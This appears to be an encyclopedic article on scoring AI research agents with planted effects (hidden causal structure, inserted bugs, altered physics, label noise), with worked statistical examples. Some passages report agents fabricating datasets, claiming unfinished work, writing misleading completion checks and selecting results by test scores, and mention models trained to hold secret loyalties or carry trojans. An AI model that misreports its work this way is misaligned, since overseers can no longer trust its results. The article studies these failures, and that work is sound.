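# Planting hidden ground truth to score open-ended machine learning discovery

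## What a planted effect is and what problem it solves

A planted effect is a phenomenon that the designers of a research task deliberately create, record in full and hide from whoever has to find it. The designers might build a hidden cause into a dataset, or put a bug in the code that trains a model. They then have an AI system investigate, and they compare its conclusion with their record. Researchers use the method to evaluate AI systems that do research, especially in machine learning, the field that builds programs by fitting them to data instead of writing out their rules.

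The AI system is usually an agent, meaning a language model connected to tools. A language model only produces text, so surrounding software treats some of that text as commands (run this program, open that file, search the web) and returns the output to the model, which then writes its next command. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or reaches a set limit. With a computer and enough time, an agent can work through a whole research project, from reading the literature to writing a paper, which someone then has to judge.

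### Why open-ended research is hard to grade

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) places research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task has a clear test of success, such as whether a proof holds or a piece of code runs. A fuzzy task has no such test, and competent people may disagree about the result, as they do about what a finding implies. Open-ended research includes many fuzzy tasks. Nobody has answered its questions yet, so there is no reference answer to compare results with.

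The traditional substitute is expert review, and machine learning has unusually good data on how well it works. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, sent a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that the committees disagreed on whether to accept 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. Committees accepting papers at random at the same overall rate would have disagreed on about 35%. About half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other. The disagreement falls to 16% if borderline cases are excused. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, analysed an earlier run of the experiment, from 2014, and traced half of the variation in reviewers' scores to subjective opinion. Among the accepted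 papers, they found no correlation between the scores and later citations.

So review does better than chance, but it is noisy and labor-intensive. The 2021 round took four months and more than 9,000 people.

A careful reader can also miss an error in a well-written report. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, collected 15 unpublished research directions from ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, along with the conditions a good follow-up paper would have to meet. Nine agents each wrote 15 papers. None of the 135 met all the conditions, and 114 failed a check for honest reporting of the work. In 90 cases the paper did not match its code, in 85 its numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 it claimed work that the agent had never completed.

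One of these failures could happen without any intent to deceive. An agent planned to test four variants of a method at two settings, but its launch script covered only one setting. It then wrote a completion checker that took its list of runs from the launch script rather than the plan. The checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned experiments had never started. A reader with only the paper would have had little chance of noticing. Lee and colleagues could catch such failures because they required the agents to submit code and logs.

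Their figures need some care because the grader was an AI model, GPT-6 Astra, which also wrote the best-scoring papers. The ranking of the agents is therefore less reliable than the overall count. The honesty check was also strict, since failing a single item meant failing the check, but 104 of the 135 would still have failed if passing nine items in ten had been enough.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that both people and AI agents will miss some errors in alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. On some fuzzy tasks, they argue, human judgement is systematically wrong, not merely noisy. Training agents on human approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents also make mistakes that no human would think to look for. A research agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model being tested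 what the test is about. A second agent may not review the first reliably if the two share training data and weights (the numbers that training adjusts), because they probably share blind spots too. In most sciences later experiments expose such mistakes, but in alignment a mistake may go unnoticed until developers release a dangerous system.

Bowkis and colleagues argue for this without measuring it, and they accept that many errors in current AI-written research are fairly easy to catch. They also think that research on making models more capable suffers less, because its targets are easier to measure. But the point about approval holds for any finding that nobody will soon test another way. Most of the follow-up studies they propose need a stand-in task with a known true answer. For these tasks, they suggest completed research too recent for the agent to have learned about, and problems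 that experts can grade but laypeople cannot. Planting an effect is another way to get a known answer.

### The parts of a planted-effect task

Lorup (2026) built 27 families of tasks for agents in *Openhagen Worlds*. One of them, the counterfeit-coin puzzle, is a small example that has all the parts. One coin in a set differs in weight from the others, and the only instrument is a balance. The designers choose the odd coin, which is the planted effect, and their record of the choice is the answer key. The experiments are weighings, and the budget is the number allowed. The agent decides which coins go on the pans, reads the result, weighs again and then commits to an answer. The grader, in this case a short program, compares the answer with the key.

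A machine learning task has the same parts on a larger scale. An experiment may be a training run that takes hours. The budget may be computing time, money or tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). The answer may be a page of prose, which another language model often grades by comparing it with the key.

Only the effect and the key need to be secret. Lorup shows the agent everything else at every turn: the objective, the allowed actions, the remaining budget, all earlier readings and the complete scoring rule, including how far off a numerical answer may be. Otherwise, an agent could fail because it misjudged what counts as an answer, and that failure would not be evidence about its skill at discovery.

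### Where designers can put the effect

The simplest place to plant an effect is in a dataset, or in a simulator that produces data on request. Designers plant relations between variables, the quantities that the data record for each case. One variable causes another if setting the first to a new value would change the second. Suppose a designer writes three rules: *Z* is a random number with variance one, *X* is *Z* plus independent noise of the same variance, and *Y* is twice *Z* plus some noise of its own. In the resulting table, *Y* rises by one unit, on average, for every unit of *X*, so an analyst who sees only those two columns may well conclude that *X* causes *Y*. But setting *X* by hand does not change *Y*, because *X* does not appear in the rule for *Y*. Statisticians call *Z* a confounder, a common cause that makes two other variables move together, and they call the set of rules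 a structural causal model. The designer wrote the rules and so knows that *X* has no effect on *Y*, and an agent with permission to set *X* can find that out. Lorup's hidden systems include causal graphs with a confounder and electrical circuits with a fault.

Researchers can also plant the effect in a training run, the process in which a program adjusts a model's weights until its outputs fit the examples. In *BuggyMLE*, Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026) start with working machine learning code and have one agent insert bugs anywhere between data loading and final evaluation. An ablation procedure then identifies which changes cause the loss of performance. A second agent must repair the damaged code without seeing the clean version or a list of the bugs. The graders run the repaired code and review it against the record of the bugs.

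Fine-tuning, the usual way to adapt a model to a new purpose, continues a finished model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. To build DEFault-bench, the benchmark in *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (2026), researchers planted documented faults in fine-tuning runs of seven models. They then tested whether each faulty run behaved differently from a clean run with the same random seeds, the numbers that fix every chance event in a run.

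Fine-tuning can also plant an effect in the finished model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained language models to flatter users or hold secret loyalties, then had an agent try to identify which behavior each model had been trained to show.

### What planting buys

The main benefit of planting an effect is an answer key that leaves little to dispute. In one of Lorup's families, the hidden truth is a rule about triples of numbers. The grader accepts any statement of the rule that agrees with the true one on all 1,000 triples in the domain, however the agent words it, and gives no credit for persuasive style.

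Designers can also repeat a planted task exactly, unlike a one-off research project. Lorup gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a fast commercial model, 84 hidden problems at its default effort, with at most 16,384 tokens per call, and it solved 32. At maximum effort, with up to 393,216 tokens per call, it solved 57 of the same problems. A scripted solver that reasons correctly from the permitted evidence solved 79. Because the problems did not change, the model's improvement can be attributed to the looser limits, and much of what looked like weak reasoning in the first run was a result of the tighter ones.

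Planting effects lets designers set how difficult a task is. Wu and colleagues put between one and about 50 bugs into each of 22 code repositories, and the success rate of the best of 14 models fell from 95% to 9% as the number of bugs rose. Adjustable difficulty is useful because agents improve quickly, and a fixed set of tasks soon fails to distinguish between them. However, changes meant to make tasks harder do not always do so. When Lorup tried harder tasks on a stronger model, extra hidden structure did not hurt its performance, but most of the longer chains of dependent questions did.

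An answer key can also come from a published study. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a study's research question and withholds the method and findings. In one task, the agent must find out how a language model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information appears in a long text. The withheld finding is that accuracy is highest when the information is at the start or end. The great advantage of such a key over a planted one is that it concerns a real phenomenon, but the study may be in the agent's training data. Wang and colleagues checked for this and found that agents did not do consistently better on older papers, although the samples were small.

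Scoring against a held-back finding also gives no credit for a sound result that the original study did not report. *TruthInsightBench* (2026) argues that a fixed answer key therefore measures recovery rather than discovery, and that people have to write and verify a key for every source paper. It drops the key and has a language model score how well the evidence supports whatever the agent claims. The problem looks modest so far in FIRE-Bench, where plausible alternative findings made up between 4.5% and 10.9% of the claims counted as wrong, depending on the agent.

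Planted keys have the same weakness, and how serious it is depends on where the effect is planted. A designer who wrote a whole simulator can work out whether an unexpected claim is true, but one who fine-tuned a model often cannot, because the training may have had unrecorded side effects. Experts can give credit for unexpected findings, but their time is scarce. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, needed days of expert review for each agent-written paper and could study only two research questions.

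### What planting assumes

These benefits matter only if the planted effect is realistic. An inserted bug may be cruder than the ones engineers make, or it may leave traces that a natural one would not. Wu and colleagues offer some reassuring evidence from an index of code complexity they built using eight public coding benchmarks. Success on their planted bugs falls as the index rises, much as it does on those benchmarks. This similarity is only in difficulty, though, and two tasks can be equally hard for different reasons. Lorup claims less, treating the 15 central families of *Openhagen Worlds* as tests of experimental reasoning, not of any particular science.

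The effect must also stay hidden until the agent has done the work. Otherwise, an agent can score as well as one that investigated by reading the answer off a file name, remembering it from a textbook, or guessing correctly when there are few possible answers. This risk is greater when designers publish the program that generates their tasks so that others can train on it, because the same program could generate the test problems. Lorup derives the test problems from a secret key and leaves out famous cases such as the twelve-coin version of the puzzle.

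The least supported assumption is that an agent's ability to find planted effects reflects its ability to make real discoveries. An agent in a planted task knows that there is something to find, and usually what sort of thing, while a researcher often knows neither. An agent can also be good at some research skills and poor at others. On *EurekaBench* (2026), where agents run long series of experiments to explain scientific observations, the strongest agents came close to human scientists in predictive accuracy but scored far lower on scientific insight. The four agents in *TruthInsightBench*, all built on the same language model, earned about 35 of 45 points for evidence that others can audit, but about 2 of 15 for testing their claims against controls and almost none of the 10 for checking them on other data. A planted task that supplies the question and the controls would have missed most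 of that gap.

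## Planting an effect in data or a simulated system

The rules behind a planted dataset or simulator, usually a structural causal model, take only a few lines of code. It is harder to choose the rules so that an agent can succeed only by investigating.

### Building the hidden system

The designer first chooses which variables exist and which cause which. Researchers draw this structure as a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effect. They usually rule out loops so that a program can compute each variable after its causes.

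The shape of the causal graph determines which skills the task tests. If *A* affects *Y* only through *B*, changing *A* still changes *Y*, so an agent looking for direct causes has to hold *B* fixed while it varies *A*. In *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), failure to hold other variables fixed accounted for 44% of the errors in graphs with such intermediate variables and 1% in graphs without them, so a benchmark with only the simpler graphs would hardly test that skill.

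The next step is to choose the equations. In a linear system, each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus noise, and the weights are the effects that go into the answer key. Other forms can be much harder. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) kept the graphs of 50 problems but replaced the linear equations with quadratic ones. GPT-5-mini, a small model from OpenAI, then predicted the target variable correctly in 24% of the problems, down from 48% with the linear equations. It still found two thirds of the arrows, but it usually got the numbers wrong.

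Noise and effect size are best chosen together, because their ratio determines how much data the agent needs. Liu and colleagues use the standard rule that, when comparing two groups, each group needs about 16σ²/δ² cases for an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ between the group averages, where σ² is the variance of the noise. Halving the effect therefore quadruples the number of cases needed. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that minimal noise halved models' performance on NewtonBench, a set of 324 tasks about altered physical laws.

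Non-Gaussian noise in a linear system can also expose the graph, because a known statistical method can then recover it from observation alone. Liu and colleagues use such noise, but they also vary the weights slightly from case to case, which breaks the method's assumptions.

The designer then decides what the agent may see and change, and must specify exactly what a change does. A standard intervention fixes a variable at a chosen value, so its causes no longer affect it. In the simulated laboratory of Yang and colleagues, entering a value replaces only the variable's baseline, and its causes still add their contributions, so an agent that enters 50 might read 63. The instructions explain this because the agent could otherwise draw false conclusions from correct readings.

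The last step is to remove names that give the answer away. Suppose a hidden cause, *Z*, drives two other variables, and the designer names the three "summer heat", "ice cream sales" and "drownings". A language model could then answer from memory that ice cream sales do not cause drownings. Liu and colleagues avoid this by naming their variables with random strings.

### A worked example

The confounded system of *X*, *Y* and their common cause *Z* is easiest to calculate with all the coefficients and noise variances set to 1:

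*Z* = *e*₁,  *X* = *Z* + *e*₂,  *Y* = *Z* + *e*₃

The noise terms *e*₁, *e*₂ and *e*₃ are independent and have mean zero. The answer key records that the effect of *X* on *Y* is 0. The agent can see *X* and *Y* but not *Z*.

Suppose that one agent, Agent A, collects observed cases and fits a straight line to them. The slope of that line is the covariance of *X* and *Y* divided by the variance of *X*. The only thing the two variables share is *Z*, so their covariance equals the variance of *Z*, which is 1. The variance of *X* is 2, because *X* is the sum of two independent terms with variance 1 each:

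slope = Cov(*X*, *Y*) / Var(*X*) = 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5

Collecting more data does not correct this. It only brings the estimate closer to 0.5.

Agent B sets *X* itself. In the simulator, this deletes the rule *X* = *Z* + *e*₂ and puts a constant in its place. The rule for *Y* stays as it was, and *X* does not appear in it, so *Y* averages 0 whatever value the agent picks. If Agent B sets *X* to 1 in one group of cases and to 0 in another, it finds:

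effect = (average *Y* with *X* set to 1) − (average *Y* with *X* set to 0) = 0 − 0 = 0

Agent A reports that *X* raises *Y* by 0.5 per unit, and Agent B reports an effect close to 0. The grader accepts a number if it falls within a tolerance of, say, 0.2 of the key. This rejects A and accepts B, provided that B has collected enough data. *Y* has a variance of 2, so by the rule above B needs 16 × 2 / 0.5² = 128 cases per group to have a good chance of detecting a true effect of 0.5. But with 128 cases per group, B's estimate has a standard error of about 0.18, and a tolerance of 0.2 would reject roughly one correct agent in four. With 1,000 cases per group, the standard error falls to 0.06 and almost no correct agents are rejected. The tolerance and the data budget therefore have to be chosen together.

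Grading by predictions instead would be risky here. On new observed cases, the rule "*Y* is half of *X*", which is false as a causal claim, has a mean squared error of 1.5, while a rule that ignores *X* has an error of 2. If the grader intervenes to set *X* to 2 and then asks for *Y*, the errors become 3 and 2, so the false rule does worse. Predictions can be used to detect a wrong cause only if they concern cases in which someone has intervened.

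The result also depends on hiding *Z*. If the agent could see *Z*, it would not need an experiment. Among cases with the same *Z*, the remaining variation in *X* and *Y* is independent noise, so a regression that includes *Z* gives *X* a coefficient of 0. If the agent could neither see *Z* nor set *X*, it would have no way to find what the designer planted.

### Paying for evidence

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark from systems like this one, but with more variables. The agent has to name the direct causes of *Y* and estimate the size of each effect. It can buy observed cases or, at a higher price, experimental ones. For the experimental cases, it chooses which variables to set and two sets of values to compare. It ends the task by submitting an answer.

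Agents get a data budget five times what a sensible strategy would use. That strategy looks at about ten cases per variable, narrows down the suspected causes, then runs one experiment on each with the other variables held fixed. A scripted solver found exactly the right causes in 299 of 300 trials with the full budget, but in only 60 of 300 with a fifth of it. So when an agent fails with the full budget, a shortage of data is not the reason.

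Scores vary widely across the 13 models. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's strongest model in the comparison, found exactly the right causes in all 15 of its problems, while another model did so in only 13% of its problems. Price and size are poor guides to performance, since one of the small, fast models beat every larger "pro" model run on the same problems.

For the most detailed experiments, Liu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-range model from Anthropic. When they gave it ready-made results from experiments that held the other variables fixed, it named the right causes in 14 of 15 problems. When the experiments let the other variables change, it named them in 9. Such experiments measure total effects, including those that pass through intermediate variables, and the model often failed to account for this.

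Agents did much worse when they had to plan the experiments themselves. Multiplying the budget by 125 raised the success rate from 17% to 78%, but mostly because the agent tested more candidates. Even with the largest budget, only 15% of its runs included an experiment that held the other variables constant. Limiting how many cases the agent could buy at once raised success from 21% to 64%. Given a written five-step procedure, three models ran controlled experiments, which they had never done unprompted. They then scored 87%, 73% and 40%, still below GPT-6 Astra. Because an interface change such as the purchase limit can triple a model's score, scores from benchmarks with different interfaces are hard to compare.

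The study reports that 94.5% of errors arose in designing experiments rather than in reading evidence, but this figure is probably too high. The scoring counts a candidate as untested unless the agent ran an experiment on it. Because all the variables in these systems are visible, an agent can also find direct causes by adjusting observed data for the other variables, as in the regression on *X* and *Z* above. An agent that tried this and misread the result would count as never having tested the candidate. Such adjustment is also practical. With four basic statistical tools and the ordinary budget, the agent analysed observations, which use little of the budget, and did better than it had without tools on 125 times the budget. The comparison between 14 and 9 correct answers is small, but it is cleaner evidence that agents are better at reasoning from good experiments than at designing them.

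### Simulated laboratories

Designers can also put the hidden system in a setting where the agent has to act. An early example is *DiscoveryWorld* (2024), a text-based simulation of a space colony called Planet X. It has 120 tasks on eight topics, such as radioisotope dating and rocket science, at three levels of difficulty. In one task the agent must find the cause of an outbreak of illness, and in another the mathematical relationship that governs a quantum reactor. A task can take hundreds of actions, and the data and solution change between versions of a task. The scoring covers the agent's procedure and explanation as well as the outcome.

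It is hard to tell how well current agents do on *DiscoveryWorld*. *Evaluating agents for scientific discovery*, an April 2026 post from Ai2, the research institute that built the simulation, reports that some of the best systems completed about 20% of the harder tasks, compared with about 70% for human scientists with advanced degrees. But Peter Jansen, who led the project, refers in the post to the best systems "a year ago", so the 20% figure seems to describe models from early 2025. Results on a newer benchmark, *Unsatz* (2026), suggest that this figure is out of date. GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of its 80 simulated worlds and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, although none of the other seven agents solved more than 24. These worlds differ from those in *DiscoveryWorld*, so the scores are not directly comparable.

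Yang and colleagues added a structural causal model to the *DiscoveryWorld* software. In their version, Planet X has a laboratory with crystals whose properties, such as temperature and conductivity, affect one another and a resonance frequency. The agent reads a couple of earlier measurements, adjusts the properties of one crystal, and then has to predict the frequency of a second crystal. The second crystal follows the same equations from different starting values, so the agent cannot simply copy a number it has seen. It may make 12 adjustments in a system with four variables. At every step it records its current hypothesis in a fixed format, as a list of causal arrows and an equation for the frequency, so a program can score the hypothesis as it develops.

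The records show that agents tend to stop early. GPT-5-mini left about half of its adjustments unused in both successful and failed runs, so the unused budget does not explain why some runs failed. *Unsatz* also suggests that budget use does not explain failure. Agents built on DeepSeek and Kimi, two Chinese model families, spent 90% of their budgets and solved about a third as many worlds as GPT-6 Astra, which spent 93%.

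A better explanation is that agents do not check their conclusions. *Can an LLM agent discover a causal law*, the project's web page, reports that the final hypotheses of successful runs match the collected data 90.8% of the time, compared with 45.6% for failed runs. When Yang and colleagues added a step that made the agent compare its hypothesis with its data before answering, accuracy on four-variable systems rose from 48% to 60%. That is six more problems out of 50, with one run each, so some of the gain may be luck. But the check takes little extra work and uses only data the agent already has.

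Their best-known result comes from giving GPT-5.2, at a high reasoning setting, observations of six-variable systems and no chance to intervene. It predicted the frequency correctly in 92% of the problems but scored only 0.47 out of 1 on the graph, because it listed only about a third of the true arrows. All the arrows it listed were correct, and it recovered the causes of the frequency and their weights perfectly, but it left out most of the arrows among the other properties. The web page describes this as the right number with the wrong graph, which makes the result sound worse than it was.

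The agent did not need them, because it can read all the other properties of the second crystal and predict the frequency from its equation alone. When the model could also intervene, its graph score rose to 0.80 while its accuracy fell to 80%. A designer who wants to know whether an agent understands the whole system should therefore ask a question that requires that understanding, such as what would happen to the frequency if someone changed a property several steps upstream.

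### Changing the laws of physics

A planted effect can also be a law of nature. Wiemann and colleagues built 22 simulated worlds in which particles attract or repel one another according to unfamiliar rules. In most of them the force between two particles acts along the line that joins them, and its strength is a function of their distance, their charges and the time:

force on *i* from *j* = *F*(*r*, *q*ᵢ, *q*ⱼ, *t*)

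Replacing the function *F* makes a new world. In one, attraction fades exponentially beyond a certain range. In another, the strength follows a cosine in time, so attraction periodically turns into repulsion. Other worlds contain invisible particles, or a drift that pushes everything in one direction.

The agent is told only that the physical laws may differ from ours. In each of up to 16 rounds, it can release test particles from positions and at speeds it chooses, and it receives their later positions with 5% noise. At the end it submits an explanation in words and a Python function that computes motion. The agent passes if the function predicts new paths to within 10% normalised error and a language model, using a rubric the designers wrote, gives the explanation at least 0.9 out of 1. The designers keep half of the worlds private, much as ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency,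 withholds the details of its own virtual worlds.

Claude Opus 4.7, one of the strongest of the 11 models, passed 26.4% of the worlds on a single attempt and 50% in at least one of five attempts. The corresponding figures for GPT-5.5 were 21.7% and 36.4%. Both models did better with experiments they chose themselves than with random ones, while open-weight models did about equally well with either.

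Two runs of Claude Opus 4.7 in the oscillating world show how much the result depends on the choice of experiments. In one run, the agent noticed that speeds rose and fell, measured the particles over longer periods and found the oscillation. In the other, it guessed early that the force simply weakened with distance. It then measured over ever shorter periods, too short to show the slow oscillation, and confidently submitted the wrong law.

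Wiemann and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 classify 50 failed runs by their main cause. In the largest group, 15 runs, the agent never considered the right kind of law. In the world with ten invisible sources of gravity, no agent proposed that anything was hidden. One agent measured an acceleration 6.7 times as large as the visible particles could produce and attributed it to noise and chaotic motion. A weakness of the classification is that the model was judging its own failures along with a competitor's, but these examples are specific enough for others to check.

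In a world with an ordinary inverse-square force, four of GPT-5.5's five runs found the correct law but failed because one test case sent a particle straight through the centre, where the force becomes infinite. The result depended on how the agent's code handled division by a number close to zero. Anyone who tests a discovered law in simulation should first submit the true law in several reasonable implementations and check that they all pass.

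### Abstract or familiar variables

Designers disagree about how much meaning the variable names should carry. Liu and colleagues remove all of it by using random strings, and the case for doing so is strong. Language models are trained on a lot of text about what causes what, so a model may answer a question about temperature and pressure correctly from memory. With random strings, the answer has to come from the data. Comparisons between models are also fairer, because they don't depend on which model was trained on more text about a field. The designer can also plant any structure, including one that would be absurd in the real world.

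Removing prior knowledge makes the task unlike real research. A scientist starts with a good idea of which causes are plausible and spends a limited budget on those, but an agent that faces 18 random strings has no reason to test one before another. The task therefore rewards systematic search more than judgement. It also doesn't measure whether an agent respects what is already known, which *EurekaBench* scores separately in problems about subjects such as fusion reactors and ice shelf flow. If an agent's usefulness depends heavily on prior knowledge, a benchmark that removes it may misrank agents for real work.

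Familiar settings can also test whether an agent gives up a belief when the data contradict it. A task built from random strings could not test this in the same way, because it has no textbook law for the agent to fall back on. Wiemann and colleagues chose laws close enough to known physics that an agent might assume the textbook version. In one world, gravity weakens more slowly with distance than the inverse-square law predicts, but an agent built on the model Qwen3.5 submitted the inverse-square law anyway. Its predictions were accurate enough to pass, but its explanation earned only half marks.

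Combining familiar names with randomly drawn relationships can mislead an agent. The crystals of Yang and colleagues have familiar properties, but the program draws the arrows between them at random. The web page calls the setting "deliberately alien" and presents this as a way to stop agents from relying on prior knowledge. However, an agent can still recognise the word "conductivity", and if it assumes that temperature affects conductivity when the hidden graph has the arrow reversed, its knowledge misleads it. Using random strings as names would avoid this problem.

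A designer can run the same hidden system under several sets of variable names instead of choosing one. Wiemann and colleagues describe PhysGym, a set of 97 physics problems that does something similar by controlling how much prior knowledge the agent receives. In the worked example above, one group of agents could see random strings for *X* and *Y*, and another could see ice cream sales and drownings. A third could see hours of exercise and physical fitness, for which common sense suggests an effect that the planted system lacks. The difference between the first two groups would measure how much prior knowledge helps when it is right. The third group would show whether agents trust the experiment when their prior knowledge is wrong.

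## Planting an effect in a training run

Planting an effect in a training run is less direct than writing a rule into a simulator, where the rule is the effect. The designer can make a background colour predict the label, mislabel a group of examples, duplicate others or alter the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights), but training determines whether the finished model behaves any differently. The designer therefore knows the cause in advance but has to measure the effect before adding it to the answer key.

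### From cause to effect

An experiment in *A Spin Glass Characterization of Neural Networks* (2025) shows that the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) can determine whether a planted effect survives training. The researchers hid a pattern in the weights of an otherwise random network and then trained the network further. With a learning rate of 0.00001, the network remained vulnerable to disturbances that matched the pattern. With a learning rate of 0.001, it resisted them, as a network trained from scratch did. An answer key that listed the vulnerability would have been correct only for the first network. Early versions of the experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, gave unexpected negative results.

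One solution is to make the effect part of the definition. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) is about networks sabotaged with poisoned training examples. It counts a set of examples as a trojan only if they change the weights so that the network classifies inputs with the trigger differently from inputs without it. Poisoned examples that don't have this effect are therefore not a trojan.

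A planted cause can also do damage that the usual measurements miss. *Plumbline* (2026), a system Amazon uses in production to check language-model training, found 61 problems, of which 32 were silent. The loss, the error that training tries to reduce, can keep falling during a run with a silent problem. Checks that compared one part of the training with a trusted reference were the first to find 29 of the 32. A designer who keeps only the faults that visibly worsen the final score will end up with few silent ones, although they made up about half of the problems *Plumbline* found.

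A designer who includes silent faults needs a clean run for comparison and a measure of normal variation. *TrainSDC* (2026) corrupts numbers inside two small language models while they train, and uses repeated runs without faults as its baseline. It also tracks how far each corrupted value makes later parts of the network depart from the clean run. With such records, an answer key could include where a fault spreads as well as whether it lowers the score.

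### Spurious features and error slices

A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. Researchers planted such features long before anyone tested agents on them. In Coloured MNIST, from 2019, the colour of a handwritten digit predicts its label in training, and the relation reverses in the test data. Waterbirds, from about the same time, places most waterbirds on water backgrounds and most land birds on land backgrounds.

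Suppose a designer wants a model to rely on the colour of an image's border instead of the shape inside it. The designer flips 25% of the labels at random, so that the shape predicts the label only 75% of the time, and then gives 90% of the training images a border that matches their label. The border now predicts the label better than the shape does, so training should lead the model to rely on it. On test images where the border matches only 10% of the time, a model that relies on the border scores 10%, while one that relies on the shape still scores 75%.

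Without the flipped labels, the shape would predict the label perfectly, and the model might ignore the border. There might then be no effect to find, even though the border would match the labels just as often. The answer key should therefore contain the measured drop in accuracy rather than the 90% match rate the designer chose.

An error slice is a group of cases on which a model does unusually badly, such as photographs of trucks at night. A designer can try to create one by mislabelling many of the training examples in that group. If the slice makes up 2% of the test set and its accuracy falls from 90% to 40%, overall accuracy falls by only one percentage point. A test set of 10,000 images would contain 200 from the slice, more than enough for the agent to confirm the 50-point drop once it looks there.

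The hard part is knowing which slices of the data to examine. If the data record ten yes-or-no attributes for each image, pairs of attributes alone define 180 slices, and about nine of these would look unusual by chance at the 5% significance level. Other slices may show real weaknesses that the designer never planted. It is therefore worth searching the clean model for weak slices too, so that a correct answer is not marked wrong because it is missing from the key.

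### A task with a known accuracy limit

Label noise is unusual because designers can calculate one of its effects without training a model. If 30% of the test labels are wrong, even the true rule reaches only 70% accuracy. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, used this limit to test Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that take a project from idea to finished paper.

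Luo and colleagues invented a task so that it could not be in either system's training data. Each example is a sequence of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether to accept it. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. They flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels without telling the systems, and gave the resulting limit on accuracy as the best known result. A score well above the limit would suggest that a system had used the test data in training.

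Neither system did so. But The AI Scientist v2 reported an accuracy of 100% in three of its 20 runs and 97.5% in another. In these runs it had used a small part of the data or made up a new dataset, and the finished papers did not always mention this. The limit therefore exposed a different flaw from the one it was designed to catch. But it can only catch flaws that push the score above it. Agent Laboratory also made up a dataset in one run, but it scored 66% against a limit of 70%, so the made-up data could be detected only from its logs and code.

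Luo and colleagues used the same invented task to test how the systems choose what to report. They took five finished experiments from each of 20 projects, ranked from best to worst on training, validation and test data, and then reversed the test scores. Researchers are supposed to select on validation data and keep the test data for a final check, so the reversal should not have affected the systems' choices. Before the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 chose the experiment with the best training and validation results 82% of the time and never chose the worst. Afterwards it chose the best 31.5% of the time and the worst 49%. Agent Laboratory changed less, choosing the best 78.5% of the time before the reversal and 43.5% afterwards.

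This is stronger evidence than a suspicious score, because only the test results changed between the two conditions. Other bad habits had less to do with getting a good score. When the systems had to choose four of 20 datasets, Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82% of its selections, although the order was random. The AI Scientist v2 favoured easy datasets, but mainly when the instructions showed the best known score for each. In that case, 47% of its choices came from the easiest level, compared with 18% otherwise.

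Both systems date from 2025 and used models that are now old, so these rates may not apply to current agents. The auditing result may stay true for longer. A language model checking finished papers for the four flaws was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. With the logs and code it was right 74% of the time, though it still wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects.

### How many runs a comparison needs

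For most planted causes, the designer and the agent both have to compare training runs. Even without any change to the code, two runs with different seeds end with slightly different accuracies. Let σ be the standard deviation of accuracy across seeds, and let Δ be the difference that the planted cause makes. An agent trains *n* models with the cause and *n* without it. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of:

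standard error = σ√(2/*n*)

To pass the usual 5% significance test, the observed difference has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For an 80% chance of passing, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. Setting Δ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for *n* gives the rule that the causal benchmark of Liu and colleagues applies to simulated cases:

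*n* = 2 × 2.8² × σ²/Δ² ≈ 16σ²/Δ²

Suppose accuracy varies by 0.4 percentage points between seeds and the planted cause lowers it by 0.5 points. Then *n* is 16 × 0.16 / 0.25 = 10.24, so the agent needs 11 runs in each of the two groups, or 22 in total. If a run takes one hour on one GPU, this comparison takes 22 GPU-hours.

With a budget of six runs, three in each arm, an agent that did everything right would detect the effect only about a third of the time. It would also overestimate the effect whenever it detected it, because only differences above 0.64 points would count as significant. A low score on such a task would therefore reflect the small budget more than the agent's ability.

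Realistic questions take more runs. Testing ten possible causes against one shared set of clean runs takes the agent 121 runs. To find out whether one change alters the effect of another, the agent has to compare four arms, and detecting an interaction of 0.5 points takes 21 runs in each, or 84 in total. The designer can also need more runs than the agent. Measuring the effect to within 0.2 points with 95% confidence takes 31 runs per arm, or 62 in total, before the first agent starts.

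Planting a larger effect is the remedy that takes the least compute. Using the same seeds in both arms also helps if the paired runs end with similar accuracies. With a correlation of 0.5 between the paired accuracies, six pairs replace 11 runs per arm. But a planted cause may change the course of training so much that the correlation disappears, so the designer should measure the correlation first.

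Lorup tests whether agents can plan at this level in a separate set of simulated laboratory tasks. The agent receives a claimed effect, the smallest difference that would matter, a budget and a tool for power calculations, and must choose the size of a replication. The grader rejects an analysis that treats repeated measurements of one animal as if they came from several animals. Agents could make the same mistake in machine learning by treating ten evaluations of one trained model as ten runs. In some tasks, the correct answer is that the evidence is insufficient, so an agent that always reports an effect will fail them.

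### Three ways to supply the runs

Repeated training is expensive, so designers look for substitutes. They can simulate the training run, or run every experiment in advance and let the agent look up the results.

| Construction | Source of the answer key | Cost of an agent's experiment | Main limit on realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real training with a planted cause | Repeated runs with and without the cause | A training run | The models are usually small |
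| Simulated training run | The designer's formula | Almost nothing | Nothing happens that the formula leaves out |
| Real workflow run in advance | Recorded results | Almost nothing, after one large initial cost | The agent can only choose experiments on record |

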